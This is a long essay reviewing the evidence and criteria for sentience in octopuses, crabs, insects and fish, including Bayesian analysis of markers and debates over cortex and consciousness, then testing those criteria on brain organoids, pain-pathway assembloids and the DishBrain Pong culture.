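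Only criteria met with high or very high confidence count towards the final grade. Seven or eight amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial", and two to "some". With one or none, sentience is "unlikely" if good studies have shown that the other criteria are not met, and "unknown" if nobody has looked.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
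|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Connections between them | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Effects of drugs or neurotransmitters | High | Very high | Low |
| 5. Trade-offs | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 6. Tending injuries | Very high | Very high | High |
| 7. Associative learning | Very high | High | Low |
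| 8. Valuing pain relief | High | Very low | Very low |
| Criteria that count | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Verdict | Very strong | Strong | Substantial |

Octopuses miss a perfect score only because nobody had directly tested whether they trade off harm against reward. True crabs, the group that includes shore crabs and edible crabs, lose three points, all because evidence is lacking. Their nociceptors quite plausibly connect to the integrative parts of the brain, as their other sensory receptors do, but the team found no study that traced the pathway. The team could not say with high confidence that any of the ten groups it scored failed any criterion.

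This means that the scores partly measure how much scientists have studied each animal. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm in huge numbers, meet one criterion with high confidence, and so do nautiluses. Birch and colleagues recommended protecting them anyway. They argued that we do the same with mammals, since much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats and nobody demands a separate study of every species. That is a reasonable argument, but the case for protecting these shrimps then rests on their kinship with crabs and not on their own score. (The authors also bent their rule slightly. Their conclusions list caridean shrimps among the animals with "substantial" evidence, though their table gives these shrimps only two criteria, which should make it "some".)

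The very high rating for drug effects in true crabs also looks generous. In one species, morphine reduced defensive reactions to electric shocks. In another, it left the crabs limp, so they may have reacted less because they could hardly move. The raters acknowledged that the opioid results fit either explanation, but they had other evidence, mainly that serotonin seems to make crabs more responsive to threats and that an antidepressant changes their preference for dark places. However, *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reports that crabs injected with acid in one leg rubbed that leg and held it off the floor, and that morphine given beforehand did not reduce this. The rubbing supports the rating for tending injuries, while the failure of morphine counts against treating it as a painkiller in these crabs. Lowering the drug rating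 to medium would move true crabs from "strong" to "substantial".

The original review did not cover insects, so a group that included Birch, Matilda Gibbons and the bee researcher Lars Chittka scored six insect orders in 2022. *Six-legged suffering*, in The Biologist, reports that adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six of the eight criteria, which counts as "strong" evidence and is a higher score than true crabs received. Adults of three more orders, including the one that contains bees, wasps and ants, reached "substantial" evidence. Geneticists have studied fruit flies for a century, which gives flies an advantage in any system that counts what scientists have shown, so it would be odd to conclude from these scores that flies are more likely to be sentient than bees.

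### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty sea snail shells and prefer some shells to others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel used this preference to test for trade-offs. They gave the crabs electric shocks through wires fixed inside the shells to see whether crabs in good shells would tolerate more than crabs in poor ones. If the crabs' response were only a reflex, the quality of the shell should make no difference.

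In one experiment, crabs left the preferred periwinkle shells at an average of 17.7 volts and the less popular top shells at 15.0 volts. In another, every crab received shocks of 8 volts. Eight of the 22 crabs in top shells left, but only 4 of the 33 in periwinkle shells did.

These results are weaker than they look. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if shell quality had no effect, was 0.0465 in the voltage experiment, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Elwood and Appel used a one-tailed test, which only considers differences in the direction they predicted. Birch and colleagues point out that the more common two-tailed test would have given 0.093, which most researchers would not call significant. The p-value in the 8-volt experiment was also just under the limit, at 0.047. The shells also differ in shape, so the wires may have pressed more closely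 against the crabs in top shells and given them a stronger shock.

Elwood and Barry Magee later tried to avoid this problem. They added the smell of a predator to the water instead of varying the shell, reasoning that a crab should be less willing to leave its shell with a predator nearby. The average voltage at which crabs left did not change. But more crabs stayed in their shells throughout, even at 25 volts, and that result was statistically convincing. However, the smell of mussels, which are food, had the same effect, and a crab weighing danger against pain has no obvious reason to endure shocks because it smells food. So odour changes how hermit crabs react to shocks, but the crabs may not be making a trade-off. Birch and colleagues settled on medium confidence, which seems about right.

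### Octopuses and pain relief

Robyn Crook's experiment, published in 2021, is the most impressive of the four described here. She adapted conditioned place preference, a test that pain researchers use on rodents. Rodents learn to avoid a chamber where they have been in pain and to prefer one where they have had relief, as *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* explains. The test's advantage is that it measures where the animal later chooses to go, which a reflex to the injury could not explain.

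Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes an experiment in which Crook let pygmy octopuses explore two chambers, one with striped walls and the other with spotted walls, and noted which one each octopus preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, into one arm of eight octopuses and shut them in their preferred chamber. Seven others got harmless salt water instead. When she gave them a free choice again, the octopuses that had received acid avoided the chamber they used to prefer, and the others kept their original preference.

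In another part of the experiment, Crook gave lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to octopuses that had received acid, in a chamber they had not preferred. They came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses that had received only salt water developed no preference for the place where they were given lidocaine, so the drug's appeal depended on the injury.

The octopuses also groomed the injected spot with their beaks, sometimes stripping away the skin, and lidocaine stopped this. Crook recorded nerve signals passing from the arms towards the brain and found that the acid set off prolonged activity, which lidocaine silenced. A continuing signal from the wound, a memory of where it hurt and a preference for where it stopped hurting are what we would expect if the octopuses were in pain.

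The octopus rating depends heavily on this one experiment, which had only seven or eight animals in each group. It is the only evidence that octopuses value pain relief, and it supplied what Birch and colleagues called the missing piece for the drug criterion. Without it, octopuses would meet at most five criteria, the same number as true crabs. Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022) have since extended part of the result to cuttlefish in *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*. Cuttlefish groomed more when they received more acid, and lidocaine reduced the grooming. If this is enough for high confidence that cuttlefish meet the criteria for drugs and for tending injuries, they would go from four criteria to six, and their rating from "substantial" to "strong". But the study measured grooming rather than which place the animals chose, so someone still needs to repeat Crook's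 place-choice test, the most important part of her work.

### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, designed a cleaner test of trade-offs than the hermit crab test. They let one bee at a time into an arena with four feeders. Two contained a 40% sugar solution, and the other two contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Each pair had its own colour. All the feeders started at room temperature. Then the researchers heated the pads under the first pair to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

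When all four feeders offered 40% sugar, heating two of them cut the heated feeders' share of the bees' visits from 50% to 30%, so the bees disliked the heat. But when the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees kept using the hot ones, and they put up with more heat as the alternative got weaker.

Bees prefer sweeter food anyway, so the experiment tested whether the quality of the alternative had a greater effect when the good feeders were hot. It did, with a p-value of 0.039 from 32 bees. That is only slightly better than the hermit-crab result of 0.047 and also calls for caution. The design is better, though, because the experiment varied colours and positions between bees and used the same feeders in both conditions, which avoided a problem like the one with the shape of the shells.

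The bees also seem to have decided before they felt the heat. They cannot tell how sweet the solution is without tasting it, yet landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on a bee's first trip to 1.09 on its last, apparently because the bees had learned which colours or places to go to. Gibbons and colleagues concluded that the trade-off takes place in the brain and draws on memory, and is not just a matter of heat receptors becoming less sensitive when sugar is present.

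In some related experiments, bees that had just received unexpected sugar responded more readily to ambiguous signals. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar might simply have increased their motivation to feed, without any emotion. Similarly, a bee might weigh heat against sugar without feeling either, if its brain just combines the two signals and acts on the stronger. But one could say the same of a hungry dog that crosses hot pavement for a sausage. Gibbons and colleagues claim only that their result is consistent with pain, which is fair.

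Other tests on bees have given mixed results. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* found that injured honeybees did not shift towards a feeder containing morphine. It also notes that nobody had reported bees giving prolonged attention to an injured body part. In 2024, Gibbons and other colleagues found similar behaviour in bumblebees, which groomed an antenna touched with a hot probe more than the other antenna.

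### Trout and acid

The 2021 review left out fish because UK welfare law already covered all vertebrates. The evidence about fish is older, and the argument about them is fiercer. In *Do Fishes Have Nociceptors?* (2003), Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle showed that trout do have nociceptors by recording from the nerve that serves the face. Of the 58 receptors they found, 22 responded to both pressure and damaging heat, and 18 of those also responded to acetic acid.

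Sneddon and her colleagues injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of trout and compared them with trout that received salt water or were only handled. The comparison fish began eating again after about 80 minutes. The fish given acid or venom took nearly three hours, breathed faster, and rocked from side to side on the bottom of the tank. Some of those given acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. In later experiments, Sneddon found that morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. She also put a tower of Lego bricks into the tank. Trout usually avoid unfamiliar objects, but those with acid in their lips showed little avoidance until they were given morphine. Sneddon attributed this to pain taking up their attention. The change is hard to explain as a reflex, since avoiding the tower isn't a response to the injury in the lips.

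In 2008 Nathalie Newby and Don Stevens could not reproduce the results. They injected acid into trout and saw no rocking, rubbing or loss of appetite. Sneddon replied that they had used much stronger acid, which might have destroyed the nociceptors, and had kept the fish in different conditions. James Rose and colleagues, in *Can Fish Really Feel Pain?* (2014), thought that even Sneddon's own fish seemed remarkably untroubled by a large dose of irritant. The disagreement about rocking and rubbing remains a weakness in the evidence. The morphine experiments are more important, because they show that a painkiller could relieve whatever changed the trout's behaviour.

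Some recent work assumes that fish feel pain, so it cannot count as further evidence that they do. In 2025, for example, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimated that a trout left to suffocate in air endures about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. The estimate may be useful to anyone choosing a method of slaughter.

### What a marker adds

These experiments are supposed to make it more likely that an animal feels, but none of them proves it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the size of the increase.

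Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 little-known kinds of animal are sentient, so that one picked at random has a 10% probability of being sentient. Suppose also that a certain marker is twice as common in the sentient kinds, occurring in 80% of them and 40% of the others. Then 80 sentient kinds have the marker, and so do 360 of the 900 non-sentient kinds. If the kind we picked has the marker, it is one of those 440, of which 80 are sentient, so the probability that it is sentient rises from 10% to about 18%.

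The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the marker is in sentient animals than in others. Here it is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, which is again about 18%. A marker with a ratio of 1 tells us nothing, however certain we are that the animal has it. That is the trouble with nociceptors. We can be very confident that an octopus has them and still have learned little about whether it feels.

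The calculation also shows why it matters whether a marker is absent or untested. The probability falls from 10% to about 4% if a good experiment shows that the animal lacks the marker, but stays at 10% if nobody has done the experiment.

We can multiply the odds again for each additional marker only if the markers are independent, meaning that once we know whether an animal is sentient, finding one marker doesn't make the others any more likely. If they are independent, a second marker of the same strength would raise the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%, and eight markers in all would raise them to 256 to 9, or about 97%. Suppose instead that the first two markers usually occur together. Among animals with the first, 90% of the sentient ones also have the second, but so do 80% of the non-sentient ones. Finding the second then multiplies the odds by only 90/80, which raises the probability from 18%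 to 20%.

The eight criteria are not independent. An animal cannot have pathways from its nociceptors to its integrative brain regions without having both, so any animal that earns the third point already has the first two. Likewise, an octopus that learns to prefer the place where it got lidocaine has shown that it can learn by association and that lidocaine affects its response to injury. Nicola Clayton, a psychologist who wrote the foreword to the 2021 review, wondered whether the two criteria about painkillers might go together, and they almost have to. The octopus's seven points are closer to three separate pieces of evidence, namely its nerve pathways, its response to pain relief and its care of wounds. That is still a good deal of evidence, but less than a score of seven suggests.

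*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) sensibly gives more weight to findings that rule out different alternative explanations than to several measures of the same response. By that standard, a second drug experiment on octopuses would add less than a good test of trade-offs, the criterion octopuses have not yet met.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows the likelihood ratios. To say that a marker is twice as common in sentient animals, we would have to know already which animals are not sentient. Researchers use substitutes, such as comparisons with humans. If humans can do something without being aware of it, as with simple conditioning, then it is probably weak evidence of sentience in a crab. Sinmez and colleagues also compare animals with artificial networks. If a network can carry out the same function, and we have no separate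 reason to think that it feels, they do not accept the function as sufficient evidence of feeling. They also cite a review that rated the evidence behind 13 of 20 pain scales for farm animals as low or very low, even though hardly anyone disputes that these animals are sentient.

The starting probability is just as uncertain, and it depends partly on evolution. The insect neurobiologist Meghan Barrett, in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond human minds* (2025), points out that if sentience evolved only once, and both mammals and crabs have it, it goes back to a very remote common ancestor. Insects and many worms would have inherited it too, unless they lost it. Barrett thinks it more plausible that sentience evolved several times, as eyes did, perhaps as many as 40 times. In that case, we could learn little about crabs from evidence about octopuses. Sentience in crabs would still be some evidence for sentience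 in insects, because insects and crustaceans are close relatives.

Barrett refuses to give insects a sentience score because, she says, the margin of error would make the number almost meaningless and someone would put it in a spreadsheet anyway. Birch and colleagues avoided numerical weights for a similar reason and called their scheme a rule of thumb. Bayes' rule is useful for finding mistakes in reasoning, such as counting the same evidence twice, even when nobody can assign the probabilities.

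### Whether pain needs a cortex

The neuroscientist Brian Key thinks that behaviour such as rubbing and rocking cannot show that a trout is in pain. His paper *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016) argues roughly as follows. Human pain depends on the cortex, since damage to the cortex can change or abolish pain. The cortex can produce pain because it has distinct layers and dense connections within and between regions. Fish have no cortex and no other structure with these features. Therefore fish do not feel pain. In Bayesian terms, Key starts with such a low probability that fish feel pain that behavioural markers can hardly raise it.

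Dozens of researchers replied to him, and most of them disagreed. His argument is weakest where it generalises from humans to all animals. The fact that humans need a cortex to feel pain doesn't show that other animals do. Humans also use the cortex to see, but fish find their way around well without one. Birch and colleagues make a similar point about octopuses, whose eyes are organised very differently from ours but are still eyes.

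Key can answer that vision in this sense is only a matter of responding to light, which a camera can do, and that nobody has shown that fish have visual *experience*. That position is consistent, and the comparison with eyes does not refute it. But he still needs a reason to think that layers and dense connections are necessary for feeling, and not just the way mammal brains happen to produce it. Birds are a problem for his argument because they seem to feel without having the six layers. He could say that their brains have the right connections in a different arrangement. But then his argument no longer depends on having a cortex, and it is an open question how different the arrangement can be. Key's argument is a reason to be less sure that fish feel than that mice do, but it does not justify his confidence that fish feel nothing.

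### A list modelled on mammals

Critics also object that the criteria describe a mammal in pain, so other animals score higher the more closely they resemble one. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while an animal whose bad experiences took a different form might meet very few.

The criteria may underrate squid. An injured octopus tends its wound, as a dog would, but an injured squid does not, even when it can reach the wound. Instead, nerves on both sides of its body become more sensitive, and it reacts earlier to approaching predators. Birch and colleagues treat this as sensitisation, which does not count towards the score, and they have low confidence that squid tend injuries. The squid may feel nothing, or it may feel vulnerable all over, which would make sense because predatory fish target injured squid. The criteria cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the squid scores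 lower in either case.

Criteria for sentience have to start from humans and other mammals because those are the only cases we are sure of. Birch and colleagues removed some of the resulting bias towards mammals by dropping the requirement for opioids. It also counts in their favour that the octopus, a distant relative of ours, scored highest in their table.

Their handling of jellyfish is less convincing. They say that scientists would not widely support criteria that an animal without a central nervous system could meet, and they cite the failure of jellyfish and sea anemones as a sign that their own criteria are rigorous. But they chose the criteria partly so that such animals would fail. That may well be the right choice, but it means the failure of jellyfish is not independent evidence that the test works.

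### Presuming that all animals are conscious

In *"All Animals Are Conscious"* (2024), the philosopher Kristin Andrews went further, arguing that scientists should presume that all animals are conscious and study *how* they are, rather than assume that an animal is not conscious until enough markers show otherwise. One of her examples is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. It already has several of the markers, since it has nociceptors, learns, and takes greater risks when hungry. If the markers are good evidence of consciousness, they are evidence that the worm is conscious. If scientists respond by making the markers stricter, as they tend to, then something other than the markers is deciding which animals they count as conscious.

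Hungry cuttlefish tolerate more danger, but Birch and colleagues do not call this a trade-off, partly because a worm does the same thing through a simple mechanism in which hunger reduces its detection of threats. They could be right about the mechanism, but someone who already presumed that the worm is conscious would not see why a simple mechanism counts against consciousness.

Andrews also argues that her presumption would be better for science. We have no agreed theory of consciousness, and we are unlikely to find one by studying only primates and rodents, whose brains are among the most complicated. Biologists learned a great deal about genetics from flies and worms, and studying simpler animals might teach us about consciousness too.

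This seems quite reasonable as a way of choosing what to study, but as a belief about animals it has an obvious problem with sponges, which have no neurons at all. If Andrews gave every animal a 100% probability of being conscious, no evidence could reduce it under Bayes' rule. Her proposal is better understood as a working assumption, which researchers can drop if it proves unproductive. But then it offers little help to someone who has to decide today how to treat a crab. It is also a presumption about consciousness, not sentience. Even if we grant that the worm has experiences, we would still want evidence much like the experiments with acid and lidocaine to tell whether any of them feel bad.

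A group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University in April 2024. Its position falls between Key's and Andrews's. Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo helped to organise it, and several hundred researchers have since signed it. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapod crustaceans and insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility when making decisions that affect the animal. A declaration signed in Cambridge in 2012 had named octopuses but not crabs or insects.

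Key could not accept the New York Declaration's claim that there is a realistic possibility that fish are conscious, whereas Andrews can accept it but would go further. The declaration does not specify how probable a realistic possibility has to be, so someone who puts the chance that bees are conscious at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it and might still disagree about what we owe to bees. Birch has proposed rules for acting on this kind of evidence that do not require agreement on a probability.

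## What happens when the animal criteria are applied to neural tissue

The eight criteria that Birch and colleagues applied to crabs and octopuses were designed for animals, not organoids, and each begins with the words "The animal". But no other sentience test for creatures that cannot speak has been used as much, so it is worth finding out how far the criteria work on lab-grown neural tissue.

### Three kinds of tissue

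The simplest case is a cortical organoid on its own. Brain organoids in one Harvard laboratory contain up to two million cells, according to The New York Times (2025). In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of cortical organoids for ten months. According to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*, the neurons fired more often over time and increasingly fired together. They also produced nested rhythms, in which the timing of a slow wave controls a faster one. When the team blocked particular chemical signals with drugs, it found that the neurons sustained these rhythms by exciting and inhibiting one another.

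The second system models the human pain pathway. Pain signals from the skin pass through sensory neurons beside the spinal cord, then the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the part of the cortex that registers touch. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford grew an organoid for each of these four parts and published the result in *Nature* in April 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* that each organoid was about 2.5 millimetres across and had close to a million cells. The team placed the four side by side, and after about 100 days they had fused into an assembloid a centimetre long. The neurons had formed connections on their own, and waves of activity began to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end.

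Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, set off waves immediately when the researchers applied it to the sensory organoid. They also altered Nav1.7, a channel in the membrane of pain-sensing neurons. Some people with mutations in this channel are extremely sensitive to pain, and others cannot feel it at all. The version linked to extreme sensitivity made waves run through the assembloid more often. When the researchers disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the rest of the chain no longer fired in step with them.

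The third system is DishBrain, the Pong culture. Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs (not the philosopher Shelly Kagan) led the work, which was published as *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022). The team spread about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones in a single layer over a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in one part of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in another part moved it down. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

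The team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies got longer in the mouse and human cultures, but not in chips without cells, in cultures that received no signal about the ball, or when random noise drove the paddle. The human cultures started out worse than the empty chips, which makes their improvement look larger, but they finished ahead of every control. In further sessions the team varied what happened after a miss. Cultures improved when a miss brought unpredictable stimulation, but not when it brought silence or when the ball simply bounced and play continued. The improvement did not reliably carry over from one session to the next.

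### Scoring the tissue

| Criterion | Cortical organoid | Pain-pathway assembloid | DishBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Absent | Present | Absent |
| 2. Regions that combine different senses | Cortical tissue, but no senses | Cortical tissue, but only one kind of input | Absent |
| 3. Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Absent | Present, if the cortical part meets criterion 2 | Absent |
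| 4. Drugs alter the response to harm | No behaviour to alter | No behaviour to alter | Not tested |
| 5. Trade-offs | Cannot show them | Cannot show them | Not tested |
| 6. Tending injuries | Cannot show it | Cannot show it | Cannot show it |
| 7. Associative learning | Not shown | Not tested | Disputed |
| 8. Valuing pain relief | Cannot show it | Cannot show it | Not tested |
| Points on a strict reading | 0 | 1 | 0 |
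| Points on a generous reading | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The anatomical criteria transfer best to tissue. The assembloid clearly has something like nociceptors, since its sensory neurons respond to capsaicin. Criterion 2 is harder to apply because it requires regions that can combine information from different senses, and the assembloid's cortical part receives only one stream of signals. A strict reader would say it has nothing to combine, but a generous reader would count it as the right kind of tissue, in which case the assembloid would also meet criterion 3.

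Criterion 4 concerns an animal's *behavioural* response to harm. If we accepted electrical waves in place of behaviour, the criterion would detect only nociception. Pașca's team hopes to look for painkillers by testing which drugs reduce the sensory organoid's electrical activity, but a local anaesthetic will quieten a nerve in a dish whether or not anything feels the difference.

The dispute about DishBrain concerns criterion 7, learning about harm. It's not obvious that unpredictable stimulation harms a layer of neurons. Kagan's team relied on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to keep their inputs predictable and so avoid noise. The neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik finds it difficult to see how a culture could interpret a pulse as reinforcement. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024), he concludes only that stimulation can change the connections between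 neurons, and he calls the statistical support weak. He does not explain why, and the p-values for the main result are very small. However, the 239 sessions behind that result came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence.

### Why missing behaviour tells us so little

Most of the blanks in the table are there because the tissue has no way of behaving. If a criterion hasn't been tested in an animal, researchers can still test it, but a cortical organoid can neither pass nor fail a test of whether it tends an injury.

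An organoid cannot rub a sore place, whether or not it is in pain, because it has nothing to rub with. The absence of rubbing is equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change our confidence that the organoid is in pain. Surgeons face a similar problem when a patient wakes during an operation but cannot move because of a muscle relaxant, although we have other reasons to think that the patient can feel, and we have none for the organoid.

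*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts organoids from some ethical review on the grounds that there is no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception. That may be true, but much of the evidence we rely on in animals is a kind an organoid could never provide.

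Kosik's stronger argument is that a body may be necessary for having feelings, and not only for showing them. A fetal brain receives signals from the gut, moves the limbs and gets feedback from those movements. An organoid has never done any of this. Kosik notes that even the philosophers' brain in a vat remembers having a body, and he says that for anyone who thinks the mind depends on bodily interaction, never having had one is a "fatal flaw". On that view, which is controversial, the missing body would be evidence against sentience. Wood and colleagues reply that organoids already form some of the relevant networks without outside input, and that people can dream or feel pain in a missing limb without a matching signal from the world. Dreaming is not a very good comparison, though, because a dreamer has years of bodily experience to draw on.

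### A pain pathway without pain

On the generous reading, by contrast, the assembloid meets three criteria, which in an animal would count as "substantial" evidence of sentience, the same grade as hermit crabs. Hardly anyone who works on it thinks the evidence is that strong. Pașca says it feels no pain because it only transmits signals that other parts of the brain would have to process before they felt unpleasant. The assembloid has some of the machinery for detecting injury but lacks regions that are critical for that processing.

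The assembloid pain circuit also lacks the descending pathway, through which the brain acts on the spinal cord to strengthen or weaken pain signals. The pain researcher Kirsty Bannister told The Scientist that such assembloids "cannot model the pain experience" (*Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*).

Pașca and Bannister are probably right that the assembloid feels no pain. But they infer this from what it lacks, not from a test it failed, so their argument will weaken as researchers add what is missing to make it a better model of pain. Bannister would like a model that includes the descending pathway, and Pașca's laboratory is trying to make the tissue mature faster, since it now resembles an early stage of fetal development.

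The criteria give a false positive here because they rely on features that occur together in animals. A crab with nociceptors and a pathway to its brain also has the rest of a working nervous system, which evolved to keep it alive. So in a crab, the pathway is some evidence of whatever usually accompanies it. In the laboratory, researchers can build the pathway without the rest of that system.

An engineer could fake the behavioural criteria too, for example by connecting the assembloid to a pump that released lidocaine whenever the waves became frequent. The tissue would be giving itself an anaesthetic when "injured", which is what criterion 8 requires, but only because the engineer had decided in advance that frequent waves would release the drug. Crook's octopuses were more convincing because nobody had arranged for them to prefer the chamber where the pain stopped.

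### The quarrel over "sentience"

DishBrain's learning is closer to real behaviour, since nobody specified which neurons should fire. The paper's title describes the neurons as exhibiting sentience, but in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "simple" circuit responses and told readers not to worry about science-fiction intelligence in a dish.

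Thirty scientists objected to the Kagan team's paper in the journal that had published it. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues singled out the claim that a single layer of neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan's team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that it had meant to give "sentience" a more modest meaning, not to exploit the word. It explained that ordinary words have technical meanings in work on the free energy principle. "Surprise" is a mathematical measure of how improbable an input is, and "sentience" means responsiveness to sensory impressions. The team denied overselling its work and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

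The original paper defines "sentience", so it would be unfair to call it deceptive. But the definition is in the introduction, and the title and conclusion use the word without it. Most people who heard about the study read only a headline, so a glossary would not have helped them. The word also has legal consequences, as it did for crabs, and a definition that required only responsiveness would be too broad for the law because it would include thermostats.

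Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argued in *Playing Brains* that, on the assumptions of Kagan's team, the design of DishBrain might risk creating artificial suffering. The team's theory holds that neurons strive to avoid unpredictable input, and the experiment used such input to train them. Kagan's team can answer that "avoid" is another technical term and implies no feeling. That is a good answer, but it also means that the experiment gives no evidence of sentience in the morally relevant sense.

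### Rhythms like a premature baby's

Trujillo's recordings attracted attention because the organoids' activity resembled that of developing human brains. According to *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*, the organoids' rhythms were comparable to those recorded through the scalps of premature babies. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes the activity of six-month-old organoids as similar to that of a fetus in the middle or late stages of pregnancy. These comparisons sound alarming because conscious pain may become possible late in pregnancy.

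But scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of a whole cortex connected to the rest of a brain and body, whereas an organoid is a few millimetres of tissue. A review from August 2026, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, advises treating organoid rhythms as immature, simplified network properties, not as equivalent to developed brain circuits. Kosik accepts that the firing looks like the patterns brains use to encode experience. He explains this by proposing that the tissue develops a framework for experience before it has any experience to encode. He leaves open whether such a framework could be conscious without any content. If he is right, the rhythm is a poor marker of sentience, because it appears in tissue that has never sensed anything.

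### Organoids old enough for school

The National Academies' 2021 finding that organoid neurons did not mature beyond the stage of a newborn's is now out of date. Paola Arlotta of Harvard told The New York Times that her laboratory had kept organoids alive for seven years, and that the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resembled those of a child in kindergarten.

The comparison is between individual cells, based partly on which genes they switch on, so an organoid can have neurons like a five-year-old's without having anything like a five-year-old's mind. Five years of experience have also shaped the child's neurons. Arlotta herself insists that organoids are "no such thing" as brains. Kosik had already warned against assigning a developmental age to a small piece of tissue, because the genes that control the timing of brain development make any such match unreliable.

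The result weakens one reason for dismissing organoids, that they are bound to remain immature. They may not always lack senses, either. Some organoids had grown light-sensitive cells by 2017, and Arlotta is now adding retina-like cells to hers. She expects stimulation to make the organoids more complex.

Wood and colleagues think that sceptics have not noticed how quickly their reasons are disappearing. Heart organoids start to beat when they are mature enough, so why should brain organoids not start to be conscious? They ask for a principle that would explain why consciousness alone should fail to appear. (They also write that organoids typically contain tens of millions of neurons. That looks too high. If an organoid 2.5 millimetres across has a million cells, one of 4 millimetres has about four million at the same density.)

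A heart organoid can beat, but it can't circulate blood without vessels and a body to supply. Nobody knows whether neural tissue could feel on its own, as heart tissue can beat on its own, or whether feeling, like circulation, needs a body. Wood and colleagues are right that the sceptics have not shown that feeling needs a body, but have not themselves shown that neural tissue can feel without one.

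### Computing with organoids

Some laboratories and companies want to use organoids as computers. In 2023 Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University converted recordings of eight people saying vowels into electrical pulses and delivered them to an organoid. After two days of training, their system, Brainoware, could tell fairly well which vowel someone had said. But most of the recognising took place outside the organoid. The organoid turned each pattern of pulses into a more complicated one, and an ordinary computer learned to identify the vowel from the result. Kosik doubts that the changes in the organoid's connections amount to learning, and again calls the statistical support weak.

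A start-up in Baltimore has announced "a new computing life form". Pașca replied that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist, thinks the project is misguided because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and will not make an all-purpose computer.

Neither of them has shown that a computing organoid could not feel, since a creature can feel without being clever or useful. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who works with Guo, considers today's assembloids too simple to suffer but worries about large arrays. Guo has built devices that each link about six organoids and hopes to link hundreds. Hyun says that if anything in this field is going to support consciousness, it will be something like those larger arrays, and he does not know how anyone would recognise when that happened.

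### What could be good or bad for an organoid

If an organoid were sentient, we would also have to work out what it wanted. Jackson points out that we understand a mouse's basic needs, but not what meeting a sentient organoid's needs would involve. Heather Browning, who worked on the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses, and Walter Veit take up this question in *The welfare of brain organoids* (2023). They begin with feelings that an organoid probably lacks. Hunger depends on signals from the gut and hormones in the blood, so an organoid in a dish is unlikely to be hungry. Cutting it is unlikely to hurt, because brain tissue has no nociceptors, though they cannot exclude something like the pain that amputees feel in a missing limb.

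An organoid's human origin doesn't help much in guessing what emotions it might have. Some psychologists think that we build most of our emotions through learning and culture, which an organoid has never had. Others recognise a set of basic emotions that we share with other mammals, such as fear, rage and play. Even these would be odd in an organoid, which has nothing to flee from and nobody to play with. Browning and Veit therefore suggest asking the simpler question of whether a given condition feels good or bad to the organoid at all.

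Animal welfare scientists usually answer that question by watching what an animal chooses. For organoids, Browning and Veit propose looking for activity in circuits like those that produce pleasure in humans, and comparing that activity under different conditions. They also suggest two measures of long-term welfare. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten faster in animals under stress, and the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, tends to be smaller in animals whose lives have gone badly. Neurons' telomeres do not seem to shorten, so researchers would have to measure those of the supporting cells.

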